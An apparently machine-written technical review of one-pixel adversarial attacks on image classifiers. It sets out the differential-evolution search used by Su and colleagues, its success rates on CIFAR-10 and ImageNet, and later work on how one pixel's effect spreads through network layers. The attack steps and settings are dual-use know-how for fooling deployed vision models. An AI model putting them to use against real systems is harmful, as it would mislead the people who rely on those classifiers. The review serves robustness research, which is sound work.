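# One-pixel attacks on image classifiers, and whether single-element attacks work on other kinds of input

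## Adversarial examples and what it means to change one pixel

A one-pixel attack makes an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the colour of a single pixel. Most later work starts from an experiment at Kyushu University in Japan. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reports that the attack changed the classifier's label for 68% of the test images from one set of very small pictures and 16% from a set of larger ones. The attack is an extreme case of a weakness researchers had known about for several years, in which a deliberate change to an input can make a neural network misclassify it even though a person would judge it the same as before. How surprising the attack is depends on how one measures the change, since by some measures changing a single pixel is not a small change.

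### What a classifier computes

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, do. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions until it arrives at one score per class. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

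pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

People read a classifier's output scores as class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest score. Research in this field often uses two image datasets. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet as some 14 million images in 1,000 classes.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.50 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and 0.08 for all other classes combined. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, here 0.08, and the label is wrong once the margin falls below zero. Moving slightly more than 0.04 of probability from "cat" to "dog" is enough to cause this. An attacker only needs to make one other class score higher than the true class, and how hard that is varies from picture to picture.

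The gradient lists how fast an output changes when each input number changes slightly, which shows which way to push each number. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs and computes logical AND, with fractions rounded to 0 or 1. At the input (1, 0.37), the network gives 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43), the correct answer is still 0, but the output jumps to 0.95. Near (1, 0), the gradient is small, and a change of the same size has almost no effect.

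Saliency is how strongly the classifier's output responds to a change in one input element. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) uses a standard definition for pixels, the largest absolute value among the derivatives of the true class's probability with respect to the pixel's three colour values. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but a one-pixel attack may turn black into white, so it takes a test to find out whether the most salient pixels are the ones that break the classifier.

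### Adversarial examples and those who make them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered in this way. The change itself is the perturbation. They took an image x and a label l that the network did not give it, and looked for the shortest perturbation r that would produce that label:

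minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where f is the classifier. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and for every network and every sample they tried they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Random noise is far less effective. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time, whereas perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, fitted to the network, brought its accuracy to zero. What matters is the direction of the change much more than the amount.

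A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. With ten classes, an attacker can try all nine wrong labels for each picture and count an untargeted success if any attempt works. Untargeted success rates are therefore higher and can't be compared directly with targeted ones.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box attacks need only the label, while others need the probabilities too. The method of Su and colleagues needs the probabilities, which is why they call it "semi-black-box" at one point.

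The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked inputs whose label changes or, for a targeted attack, changes to the chosen label. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters counted images that the network already misclassified, since those need no attack. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried, so a stronger attack could still lower it.

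### How large is one pixel?

Researchers usually measure a perturbation in one of three ways. Carlini and Wagner set them out as follows.

- The L0 size is the number of elements that change, however much each changes.
- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one number.

The L0 size of a change to a colour image depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, but in the attack by Papernot and colleagues, each colour value counts separately, so one fully changed pixel has size 3. The first convention is more natural here, and it makes a one-pixel attack an attack with L0 size at most 1 and no limit on the new colour. One-pixel attacks belong to the wider family of sparse attacks, which may change a few elements, each by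 any amount.

Two perturbations of a 32 by 32 picture can have almost the same Euclidean length even if one changes a single pixel and the other changes them all. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the length is √3, about 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, or eight of the brightness steps used in image files, gives a length of (8/255) × √3,072, about 1.74. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, there are 150,528 numbers, so the second length grows to about 12.2 while the first stays at 1.73.

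| Picture | Change | Pixels changed (L0) | Length (L2) | Largest change (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | One pixel, black to white | 1 of 1,024 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 32×32 | Every number by 8/255 | 1,024 of 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 224×224 | One pixel, black to white | 1 of 50,176 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 224×224 | Every number by 8/255 | 50,176 of 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Changing one pixel from black to white is the smallest possible change by number of pixels and the largest possible by L-infinity. On a small picture, its length is about the same as that of a faint change to every pixel, and on a larger picture it is one-seventh as long as such a change. Black to white is the most favourable case for the attacker, because a pixel that starts at mid-grey can change by only half as much, about 0.87. A person may still notice a one-pixel change, such as a white dot on a dark background, but the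 picture remains an adversarial example as long as they would give it the same label as before.

Changes of equal length can also differ in effect. If a classifier's margin responded linearly and equally strongly to every input number, shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, each in the harmful direction, would lower the margin 32 times as much as flipping one pixel from black to white. At 224 by 224, the ratio would be nearly 1,600. If single pixels do change labels, then either the margin was already thin or the real network responds far less evenly, with very strong responses in a few places. The same calculation suggests that one-pixel attacks weaken as pictures grow, but it doesn't establish this, because large and small pictures usually come with different networks and different numbers of classes.

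Higher resolution also makes the search longer. With 256 levels for each colour channel, a 32 by 32 picture has about 17 billion possible one-pixel versions, and a 224 by 224 picture has about 840 billion. Nobody tries them all, so when a search finds no harmful pixel, there may be none or the search may have missed it.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites work concluding that a defence against attacks limited by one measure of size does not stop attacks limited by another. The survey also reports that guarantees under two measures can be enough to derive guarantees for a whole family of measures, but that family includes only true lengths, and a count of changed pixels is not a true length. A network that withstands faint changes to every pixel may therefore still fail when one pixel changes completely.

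### Before the one-pixel attack

Two earlier attacks had cut the number of changed pixels to a few per cent. Papernot and colleagues based theirs on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The attack is white-box and targeted, and they tested it on greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. At each step, the program looks for pixels that, when brightened, raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. It sets those pixels to full white, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

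The program picks pixels in pairs because very few single pixels met both conditions, raising the target class and lowering the others. In the paper's example, brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the others by 0.1. A second pixel lowers the others at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Together they meet both conditions, with a net rate of +4.5 for the target and −5.9 for the others. In 270,000 attempts, one for each wrong label of 30,000 digits, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time. Successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, or 4.02%. Human volunteers correctly named about 90% of the altered digits when fewer than roughly 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95% of unaltered digits.

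Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested whether changing one pixel could be enough, without using gradients. They drew 1,000 test images from each of several collections, picked pixels at random, replaced each in turn with an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, at the most extreme setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried were enough to change it. This setting allowed values far outside the range of any real colour, so many of these inputs were not images in the ordinary sense. On pictures of 96 by 96 pixels they found fewer such pixels, and suggested that a single pixel may matter less at higher resolution. For ImageNet they changed 50 pixels at a time, which is about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 picture, roughly the same share as one pixel of a 32 by 32 picture.

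Their main attack keeps all values within range but changes more pixels. It starts with a random tenth of the picture's pixels, tests a strong change to each one, and ranks them by how far the probability of the true class drops. It then alters the best five and continues the search in small squares around them, for up to 150 rounds. On CIFAR-10, this raised the error rate of two kinds of network from below 20% to about 98%. The images that fooled the networks had an average of 31 to 38 of their 1,024 pixels altered.

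The 2016 paper plots both the share of harmful pixels and the share of images that had at least one, although Su and colleagues later wrote that it had obtained no quantitative results on single pixels. They also wrote, fairly, that it had used single pixels only as a starting point. It did not systematically test one-pixel changes restricted to colours that an image can actually contain.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

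It is tempting to ask whether one-pixel attacks "transfer", but the word covers two separate questions.

To test cross-model transfer, someone makes an adversarial example for one network and feeds it unchanged to another. Szegedy and colleagues gave the first evidence of transfer, using several small networks for handwritten digits, and the error rates varied widely. Examples made for one simple linear classifier caused an 87% error rate on a closely related one, while examples made for that second classifier caused only a 2% error rate on a network with two hidden layers. Between two networks that differed only in the width of their layers, examples made for the wider one caused a 20% error rate on the narrower, while those made for the narrower caused 7% on the wider. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found that 25% to 43% of their altered CIFAR-10 images also fooled modified versions of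 the original network. All of these perturbations changed many pixels, so we can't tell from these figures how often one-pixel examples transfer.

Attackers can also use a second model without transferring finished adversarial examples from it. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a black-box attack that tests pixels one after another, uses a substitute network to choose which pixels to try first, then adjusts the attack using the target's outputs. This depends less on the similarity between the two networks, because the important pixels need only be roughly the same for both and the perturbation itself doesn't have to transfer.

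To extend the one-pixel attack to another type of input, an attacker starts afresh with a sentence, a sound recording or a network of linked records, and tests whether changing one word, one sample or one node is enough to fool a classifier. The general name for this is a single-element attack. Whether it works on text is a separate question from whether a picture altered to fool one classifier also fools another, and either could happen without the other.

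*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) assesses 32 studies and lists transferability among the persistent gaps. It excludes speech, tables and time series, so it does not address whether single-element attacks work on other kinds of input. Any study of that question has to account for how much of the input one element makes up, since one pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image but one word is a twentieth of a twenty-word sentence.

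## The 2017 experiment: one changed pixel on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already found single pixels that could change a label, but at their most extreme setting those pixels held values that no real image contains. Su and colleagues kept the one-pixel limit but replaced random trial with a search method called differential evolution. Their success rates ranged from 16% to 72%, depending partly on the network but much more on the images attacked. The commonly cited 68% comes from a set that includes damaged images, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 images the attack worked less than half as often.

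### The search problem

Let f_adv(x) be the probability that the network gives to a chosen wrong class for the image x. The targeted attack is then an optimisation problem:

maximise f_adv(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d

Here e is the perturbation and d is the number of pixels that may change, so d = 1 for the one-pixel attack. The untargeted attack on ImageNet instead searched for the pixel change that most lowered the probability of the true class.

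A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, each of which can be set to any of 256³ colours, giving about 17 billion one-pixel versions. A computer that classified a thousand versions every second would need 199 days to check them all. The search that Su and colleagues ran tries at most about 40,000, or roughly one in 430,000. Their success rates are therefore lower limits on the share of vulnerable pictures. They expected higher rates from a longer search or a larger population.

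The search doesn't use gradients, so it also works where a network has no usable gradient. Su and colleagues reported in an early version of the paper that their classifier sometimes gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and all others 0. They could not calculate a gradient in those cases, but a few rounds of differential evolution shifted the output.

### Differential evolution, step by step

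Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate solutions and builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel attack needs fifteen numbers, and a five-pixel attack needs twenty-five.

The search starts with 400 candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the picture, and their colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of these values fall below 0 or above 255, so any implementation has to bring them back into range. The program places each candidate's pixel in the picture, runs the network and records the probability of the target class as the candidate's fitness.

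In each generation, the program makes one child for each of the 400 places in the population. It picks three different candidates at random, r1, r2 and r3, and combines them:

child = x_r1 + F × (x_r2 − x_r3), with F = 0.5

Suppose the three candidates are these:

- r1 = (10, 20, 200, 40, 90)
- r2 = (14, 8, 120, 220, 30)
- r3 = (6, 12, 60, 180, 70)

The difference between r2 and r3 is (8, −4, 60, 40, −40), and half of it is (4, −2, 30, 20, −20). Adding this to r1 gives the child (14, 18, 230, 60, 70), a reddish pixel in column 14, row 18.

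The child then competes only with its parent for a place in the population. If the parent raised the probability of "dog" to 0.12 and the child raises it to 0.31, the child replaces the parent. If the child reaches only 0.09, the parent stays. Other candidates don't affect this comparison, even if one has already reached 0.60. Because a strong candidate can't replace the whole population at once, the search keeps exploring several parts of the picture. Many versions of differential evolution also use crossover, which mixes the child's numbers with its parent's. Su and colleagues left this step out, so the child need not resemble the parent it competes with.

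The process runs for up to 100 generations. It stops early in the targeted attacks on Kaggle images if the target class's probability passes 90%, and on ImageNet if the true class's probability drops below 5%.

Earlier versions of the paper, including the one Su and colleagues posted in February 2018, give the update formula with a plus sign, as x_r1 + F(x_r2 + x_r3). The final version has the standard minus sign. With a plus, the three candidates above would produce (20, 30, 290, 240, 140), whose red value is too high for an image. Such results would be common, because adding half of two other candidates doubles a typical value. An average column of 16.5, for example, becomes 33, which is past the edge of the image. Subtraction also shrinks the steps as most candidates gather around one promising pixel, because the differences between them become small. The search then refines that pixel,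 whereas a sum would keep producing new candidates far from it. The plus sign is almost certainly a printing error, not the formula the program used to produce the results.

### Two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures

The CIFAR-10 targets were three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. AllConv consists almost entirely of filter layers, Network in Network (NiN) adds filters that process one position at a time, and VGG16 is a deeper stack that ends in fully connected layers. They mislabelled between one in eight and one in six unaltered pictures.

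For the main experiment, Su and colleagues drew 500 random pictures for each network and launched nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for every wrong class. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked. The pictures came from the 300,000-image test set of a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The researchers found that the set contained duplicates, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some pictures with a few random bad pixels. They presented this as a realistic test, since images in use often contain noise.

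They later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, this time using only images that the network classified correctly. They made small changes to AllConv and NiN, retrained the networks, and used 500 images for the untargeted attack and 300 for the targeted one.

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Kaggle images, untargeted success | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
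| Kaggle images, targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Kaggle images, random search, untargeted | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original images, untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original images, targeted success | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

Earlier versions of the paper give 72.85% for NiN on the Kaggle images, but the final version gives 71.66%. Each targeted rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, with nine attempts per picture. Multiplying the rate by nine therefore gives the average number of wrong classes that one pixel could reach. The average is 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 classes on the Kaggle images, as the paper reports, but only 0.3 to 0.5 on the original images.

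Su and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to the networks being more accurate and more confident on the cleaner pictures. On a blurred or clipped picture, a classifier's top label tends to lead by only a small margin. The way the researchers counted successes also matters, because on the Kaggle set they kept misclassified pictures and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. The attack still had to change that label to succeed, but networks are often unsure about pictures they get wrong, which makes those pictures easy targets. Some successful attacks may even have changed a wrong label to the right one, and the result would not count as an adversarial example.

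On the original test set, which gives the fairer figure, changing one pixel broke just under 30% of correct classifications, averaged over the three networks. If the retrained networks kept about the same accuracy as before, they would still label 57% to 66% of all test images correctly under this attack, though a better search could lower that range.

The original set is also preferable because its untargeted rates fit the stated sample size. Any rate measured on 500 images must be a multiple of 0.2%. The untargeted rates on the original images are multiples of 0.2%, corresponding to 113, 176 and 157 images, but none of the Kaggle rates is. Either the Kaggle rates were not based on the stated 500 images each, or the authors calculated them in a way they did not describe.

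The most resistant network also changed, from AllConv on the original images to VGG16 on the Kaggle images. With 500 images, a success rate near 30% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The gap between NiN and VGG16 on the original images could therefore be chance, but AllConv's lower rate probably isn't.

Su and colleagues also report the average probability that the networks assigned to the wrong class after a successful attack. It was 68% to 79% on Kaggle images, against 54% to 60% in the untargeted attack on the original images. Part of this difference comes from the stopping rule. On the original images, the search ended as soon as the new class overtook the old one, so it didn't raise the probability any further.

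### More pixels, and which classes give way

Allowing three pixels on the Kaggle images raised the targeted success rate to 40.57% and the untargeted rate to 86.53%. With five pixels, the rates were 44.00% and 86.34%. The three-pixel and five-pixel results may come from different networks, so the apparent lack of much gain beyond three pixels is uncertain. According to the paper's description of the experiment, both attacks were run on AllConv, but the heading of the results table assigns the five-pixel attack to NiN. The figures still indicate that most images that withstood one changed pixel did not withstand several.

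The attack succeeded far more often between some pairs of classes than others. It could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. Cats and dogs were also easy to turn into each other on the original images. Attacks usually worked about equally well in both directions, as one would expect if the two classes are adjacent and many images of each are close to the border between them. Ships were an exception. On the original images, one pixel often turned a ship into an airplane but seldom did the reverse. With NiN on the Kaggle images, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but images of other classes rarely became ships. The other networks did not show this pattern, and the authors concluded that an attacker would find it hard to exploit.

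A few pictures were extremely vulnerable. One photograph of a dog could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes, each through a different single pixel and each with a probability near 100%. Among the original images that could be misclassified, each could be changed into an average of 1.3 wrong classes on AllConv and NiN and 1.7 on VGG16, judging by the targeted results. A targeted search sometimes produced a wrong class other than the target, which was not counted as a success.

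### Does the search do better than luck?

Su and colleagues also tried random pixels in random colours on the Kaggle images. This changed the label of 49.70% of the images on AllConv, 41.72% on NiN and 15.57% on VGG16. Differential evolution's success rates were higher by 19, 30 and 48 percentage points respectively. Its advantage was largest on VGG16, where pixels that can change the label seem to be rarer and so harder to find at random.

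The strength of the random-search baseline depends on how many random pixels it tried, and the paper gives two incompatible numbers. It describes a search with 100 attempts per picture, but a few lines later it says both methods had the same budget of 80,000 evaluations. Neither number matches the paper's description of differential evolution, which uses up to 40,000 evaluations for one targeted attack and therefore up to 360,000 for the nine attacks behind each untargeted result.

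The two answers imply very different numbers of harmful one-pixel changes. Take an image on which random search has an even chance of success. If that takes 100 attempts, about 0.7% of the image's one-pixel versions must be harmful, or some 119 million. If it takes 80,000 attempts, the share is below 0.001%, or about 150,000 versions. The authors' conclusion that harmful pixels are "quite common" on AllConv and NiN follows easily if random search made 100 attempts, but much less clearly if it made 80,000. With 100 attempts, much of the advantage of differential evolution could also come simply from trying hundreds of times as many pixels.

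A successful attack on the CIFAR-10 networks took an average of 16,000 evaluations for AllConv, 12,400 for NiN and 20,000 for VGG16. Each evaluation is one query to the network, so an attacker working through an online service would typically need thousands of queries to change one label. For each network, the program changed the pixel's colour values by roughly half their range, with averages of 123 steps out of 255 for AllConv and 145 for VGG16.

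### One pixel in a larger picture

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with images they had resized to 227 by 227 pixels. These have about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but the researchers kept the same search budget for lack of time. They report an untargeted success rate of 16.04%, and successful attacks took 25,600 evaluations on average.

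It isn't clear how many pictures this rate covers. An earlier version of the paper gives 150 and the final version 105. No whole number of pictures out of either total comes to 16.04%, but 17 out of 106 does. If the test used 106 pictures, the sample is so small that the real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. AlexNet mislabelled 42.7% of ImageNet pictures without any attack, and the paper does not state whether the test included such pictures.

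An earlier version of the paper by Su and colleagues reported a much higher rate, 41.22% of 600 ImageNet pictures. The difference is too large to be chance. The final version uses pictures from the test set instead of the validation set, and it describes converting them to a lossless file format before resizing. Su and colleagues warn that other ways of preparing the pictures, such as cropping, can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success. Preparation is therefore a likely cause of the drop, but they did not test it.

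AlexNet also made these errors with low confidence. In the final version, the winning wrong class had an average probability of 22.91%. That is about 300 times the average for the other 999 classes, so Su and colleagues go too far when they interpret the result as the attack making AlexNet's output almost uniform. Their other explanation is better. The search only lowered the probability of the true class and didn't try to raise that of any particular wrong class, so whichever class was next took over. A system that ignores labels with low probability would discard many of these errors.

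The authors concluded that the attack "generalizes well to large size images". The ImageNet result shows that changing one pixel among more than 50,000 can sometimes be enough, but the success rate is lower than on any of the CIFAR-10 networks. The ImageNet search also covered a far smaller share of the possible changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to image size.

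### How the published figures changed

The success rate and average confidence in the paper's abstract changed between versions. An early version reported that changing one pixel changed the label of 73.8% of the images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. A later abstract gave a rate of 70.97% and a confidence of 97.47%. The figures were 68.36% and 73.22% by February 2018, and 67.97% and 74.03% in the final version of 2019. Surveys of the field kept citing the 70.97% rate after later versions replaced it.

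The success rate barely changed. The fall in confidence from 97% to 74% matters more, because a network at 97% is almost certain of its wrong answer, while one at 74% still gives considerable probability to other classes. The description of the images also changed. The February 2018 version describes them only as the CIFAR-10 test set, whereas the final abstract specifies the Kaggle set, and the body of the paper adds the experiment on the original images. Anyone who quotes the older abstract therefore presents a result on altered images as a result on the standard benchmark.

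Both of the later CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the three networks. The 67.97% in the final abstract is the mean of 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53%, so it does not mean that 67.97% of the pictures fooled all three networks. The authors searched separately for each network and did not report whether a picture altered to fool one also fooled another. Their claim that the vulnerability holds across network structures means that the attack works on each of the three.

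### What the authors concluded

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because many tiny changes, one to each input number, add up to a large change in the output. Su and colleagues argued that this assumption might be unnecessary, since they had changed only one pixel. But they had changed that pixel by about half its range. Their result shows that a large change in one place can flip a label, which doesn't count against the idea that thousands of tiny changes can do so too. The two explanations may each be right about a different kind of attack.

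They also claimed, in a comparison based on the original images, that changing one pixel is enough to fool the network on most natural images. This is false for that set, where the one-pixel attack had success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%. In the same comparison, a gradient-based attack that changes every pixel had a success rate of 91% to 94%.

Their geometrical interpretation holds up better. Most earlier work searched around an image by moving a short distance in any direction, whereas a one-pixel search moves any distance in very few directions, so it can find class boundaries that are far from the image. An early version of the paper suggested that an image no single pixel could break might lie inside a long, thin tube of its own class, far from a boundary along the tube but close to one in other directions. This would explain why such images were misclassified once the attack could change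 three or five pixels. The idea remained a conjecture, and the experiment recorded only the network's outputs, so it could not show what happens inside the network. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, by Vargas and Su, later examined that question using ResNet, a deeper network.

### The 2018 follow-up

The first attack ignored how visible its pixel was, and all of the change sat in one place. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, allowed five pixels instead and made the search pay for every change of colour. Each candidate now received a score to be made as small as possible:

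score = 0.25 × P + 0.75 × C

P is the probability of the class that the network first chose, and C is the average colour change per altered pixel, summed over red, green and blue and divided by 256. With these weights, leaving the picture untouched when the network is fully certain scores 0.25, and even a change that brings P down to zero scores worse than that if it shifts each colour value by more than about 28 steps. The search therefore produced faint changes, mostly between 15 and 26 steps per colour value, compared with more than 120 in the one-pixel attack. In Euclidean length, shifting five pixels by 20 steps each is a little over a third of the change made by shifting one pixel by 123.

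With F = 0.5, this attack changed the label of 72.29% of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures on AllConv, 78.24% on NiN and 61.28% on VGG16. These rates can be compared with the Kaggle results but not with the 23% to 35% on the original images, because Su and colleagues again started from the label the network gave, whether or not it was correct. The 78.24% on NiN is lower than the 86.34% for the earlier five-pixel attack, which had no colour penalty.

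Su and colleagues also tested whether other settings would improve the search. Lowering F from 0.9 to 0.1 makes each move in the search smaller. On AllConv this reduced the success rate slightly, from 72.00% to 70.63%, and the average colour change from 25.71 to 20.32 steps. They inferred that good candidates lie in clusters, so that small moves from one tend to find another that is slightly better. Adding crossover, which the original attack lacked, made little difference, with success rates between 70.86% and 72.29% across nine combinations of settings. They took this to mean that position and colour have to fit each other, and that a harmful position seldom stays harmful when given another candidate's colour. But a test on 500 pictures is too small to show whether crossover is useless or slightly useful.

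The search was slow even compared with the first attack. It was supposed to stop once a score fell below 0.007, but that required the three colour changes to total less than about two and a half steps. On average, every variant used its full 40,000 evaluations.

On AlexNet, the attack changed the labels of 31.87% of 250 ImageNet pictures when F was 0.1, with an average colour change of only 2.36 steps. This is surprising because the attack changed only five of more than 50,000 pixels, and those only slightly. Either those pictures were already very close to a decision boundary, or the count included some that the network had mislabelled before the attack. The follow-up has no results for clean, correctly classified images that could show which explanation is right.

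The authors conceded that an attacker who can change one pixel can usually change five, and that even a one-pixel attack needs access to the whole picture to find the right pixel. The one-pixel limit is therefore more useful for studying a network than for describing what real attackers can do. Both papers tested only pictures. Su and colleagues suggested that the one-pixel attack might extend to natural language processing and speech recognition, but left this to future work.

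## How one pixel reaches the output: the 2019 ResNet and LeNet study

In 2019 Vargas and Su repeated the one-pixel attack and recorded what changed in the layers between input and output. The effect of one pixel often spread across a whole layer, but it did so in failed attacks too. They also found that a colour change that fools the network at one pixel often also works at an adjacent pixel. They concluded that the weak points are regions of the image, not single pixels, but their test cannot establish this. Another common explanation, that the attack works by changing a pixel with high saliency, is only partly correct.

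### Propagation maps

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Vargas and Su ran the clean picture and the altered picture through the same ResNet and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. They then reduced the differences to one grid per layer, which they called a propagation map. Each position in the grid holds either the largest difference across all filters or the average difference:

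PM_max = maxₖ |Fₖ − F′ₖ|

PM_avg = (1/n) × Σₖ |Fₖ − F′ₖ|

Here Fₖ is the feature map of filter k for the clean picture, F′ₖ is the same map for the altered picture, and n is the number of filters.

Suppose a layer has two filters, whose values at some position are 2 and 5 for the clean picture and 6 and 4 for the altered one. The absolute differences are 4 and 1, so the first map holds their maximum, 4, and the second holds their mean, 2.5. The 2019 version of the paper omits the absolute-value signs from both formulas, which would give 1 and −1.5 and hide the larger change. The 2020 workshop version by Vargas and Su adds the signs. The omission was probably a printing error, since the 2019 text refers to absolute differences.

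The 2019 study used CIFAR-10 pictures and the original search settings, and counted an attack only if the network had classified the clean picture correctly. Of 1,000 attacks on ResNet, 318 succeeded.

In a successful attack, the difference that the changed pixel makes in the feature maps starts as a small spot and widens from layer to layer. By the last layer of the study's main example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and some differences were nearly as large as the highest value in the clean feature maps. The maximum difference rose and fell from layer to layer, while the average stayed roughly level. Most of the difference was in a few of the feature maps.

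Convolutional networks allow this spread by design, although Vargas and Su found it surprising. With 3×3 filters, a changed pixel can affect positions one step away in the first layer, two steps away in the second, and so on. After 16 layers, a pixel in the middle of a 32×32 image can affect every position, and fewer layers are enough if the network shrinks its feature maps along the way. The fact that the effect stayed strong is more informative than its spread, but the maximum across filters can exaggerate it, because one strongly affected filter makes a position look bright even if the others hardly change.

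### Failed attacks can spread just as far

Vargas and Su also moved the changed pixel to positions where it no longer changed the label. In a picture of a cat, the difference faded and was almost invisible by the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it reached the last layer at least as strongly as in the successful example, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%. In a picture of an airplane, it spread similarly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

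The horse attack nearly worked, so its strong spread is easy to understand. The airplane attack may not show that an effect can spread widely and do little harm, because probabilities are a poor measure of harm when they are close to 100%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a better measure because they show how far the true class is ahead of all the others combined. For the horse, the log-odds fell by 4.5, from 4.6 to 0.1. For the airplane, the drop depends on the exact starting probability, which was rounded to 100%. If the network started at 99.6%, the log-odds fell by only 0.9. If it started at 99.9999%, they fell by 9.2, twice as much as for the horse. The pixel may therefore have done great damage and failed only because the airplane had such a large lead.

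Vargas and Su then compared the average maps of the 318 successful attacks and the 682 failed ones. The pixels changed in successful attacks were mostly near the centre of the picture, while those in failed attacks were farther out and more evenly scattered. Otherwise the two groups looked much alike, and the average difference in each layer did not distinguish them.

One likely reason is that a propagation map shows how much the features changed but not in which direction. In a ResNet, a final linear layer turns the last features into class scores. Suppose raising feature A by 1 raises the margin by 1, and raising feature B by 1 lowers it by 1. If both features fall by 3, the margin stays the same. If A falls by 3 and B rises by 3, the margin drops by 6. Both cases produce the same propagation map, since each feature changed by 3.

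The two groups also consist of different attacks, presumably on different pictures. The search looks for the most damaging pixel in each picture, so its changes may affect the network about equally in both groups and succeed only where the margin is small. The search could also explain part of the difference in position, because it starts with candidates all over the picture, and they have nothing to converge on if no pixel does much damage. A fair comparison would use successful and failed changes in the same picture and measure the margin directly. Vargas and Su moved the pixel within a picture, but they show only three examples.

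### Moving the change to another pixel

To test how much the pixel's position matters, Vargas and Su took every successful attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and repeated the same change twice, once on a random pixel and once on one of the eight pixels next to the original. They tested ResNet and LeNet, a much smaller and older convolutional network.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the original attack | 59% | 33% |
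| Successful attacks repeated elsewhere | 2,934 | 1,638 |
| Same change still works on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change still works on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks, not of all pictures. For LeNet, the change was about seven times as likely to work on an adjacent pixel as on a random one, and for ResNet it was ten times as likely. With this many attacks, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

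On ResNet, the random-pixel rate of 3.1% also suggests that about 32 of the 1,024 positions in each broken picture are vulnerable to that one change. Only two or three of these are among the original pixel's eight neighbours, so most must be farther away. They could form a larger patch around the original pixel or lie elsewhere in the picture. The figure of 32 is an average, and a few very fragile pictures may account for much of it.

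Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable parts of a network are "neither neurons nor pixels but some receptive fields". A receptive field is the region of the input that affects the output of one unit in the network. They reasoned that a filter combines all the pixels it covers, so changing any one of them changes the result, and changing its neighbour should have much the same effect. They took the similar rates on two very different networks as further support.

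This argument has gaps. A filter gives different pixels different weights. An edge filter might have the weights −1, 0 and +1, so brightening a pixel can raise or lower the filter's output, depending on which side the pixel is on. Also, if a whole receptive field were vulnerable, the attack should succeed on far more than a third of the neighbouring pixels, because two adjacent pixels share most of the receptive fields in the deeper layers.

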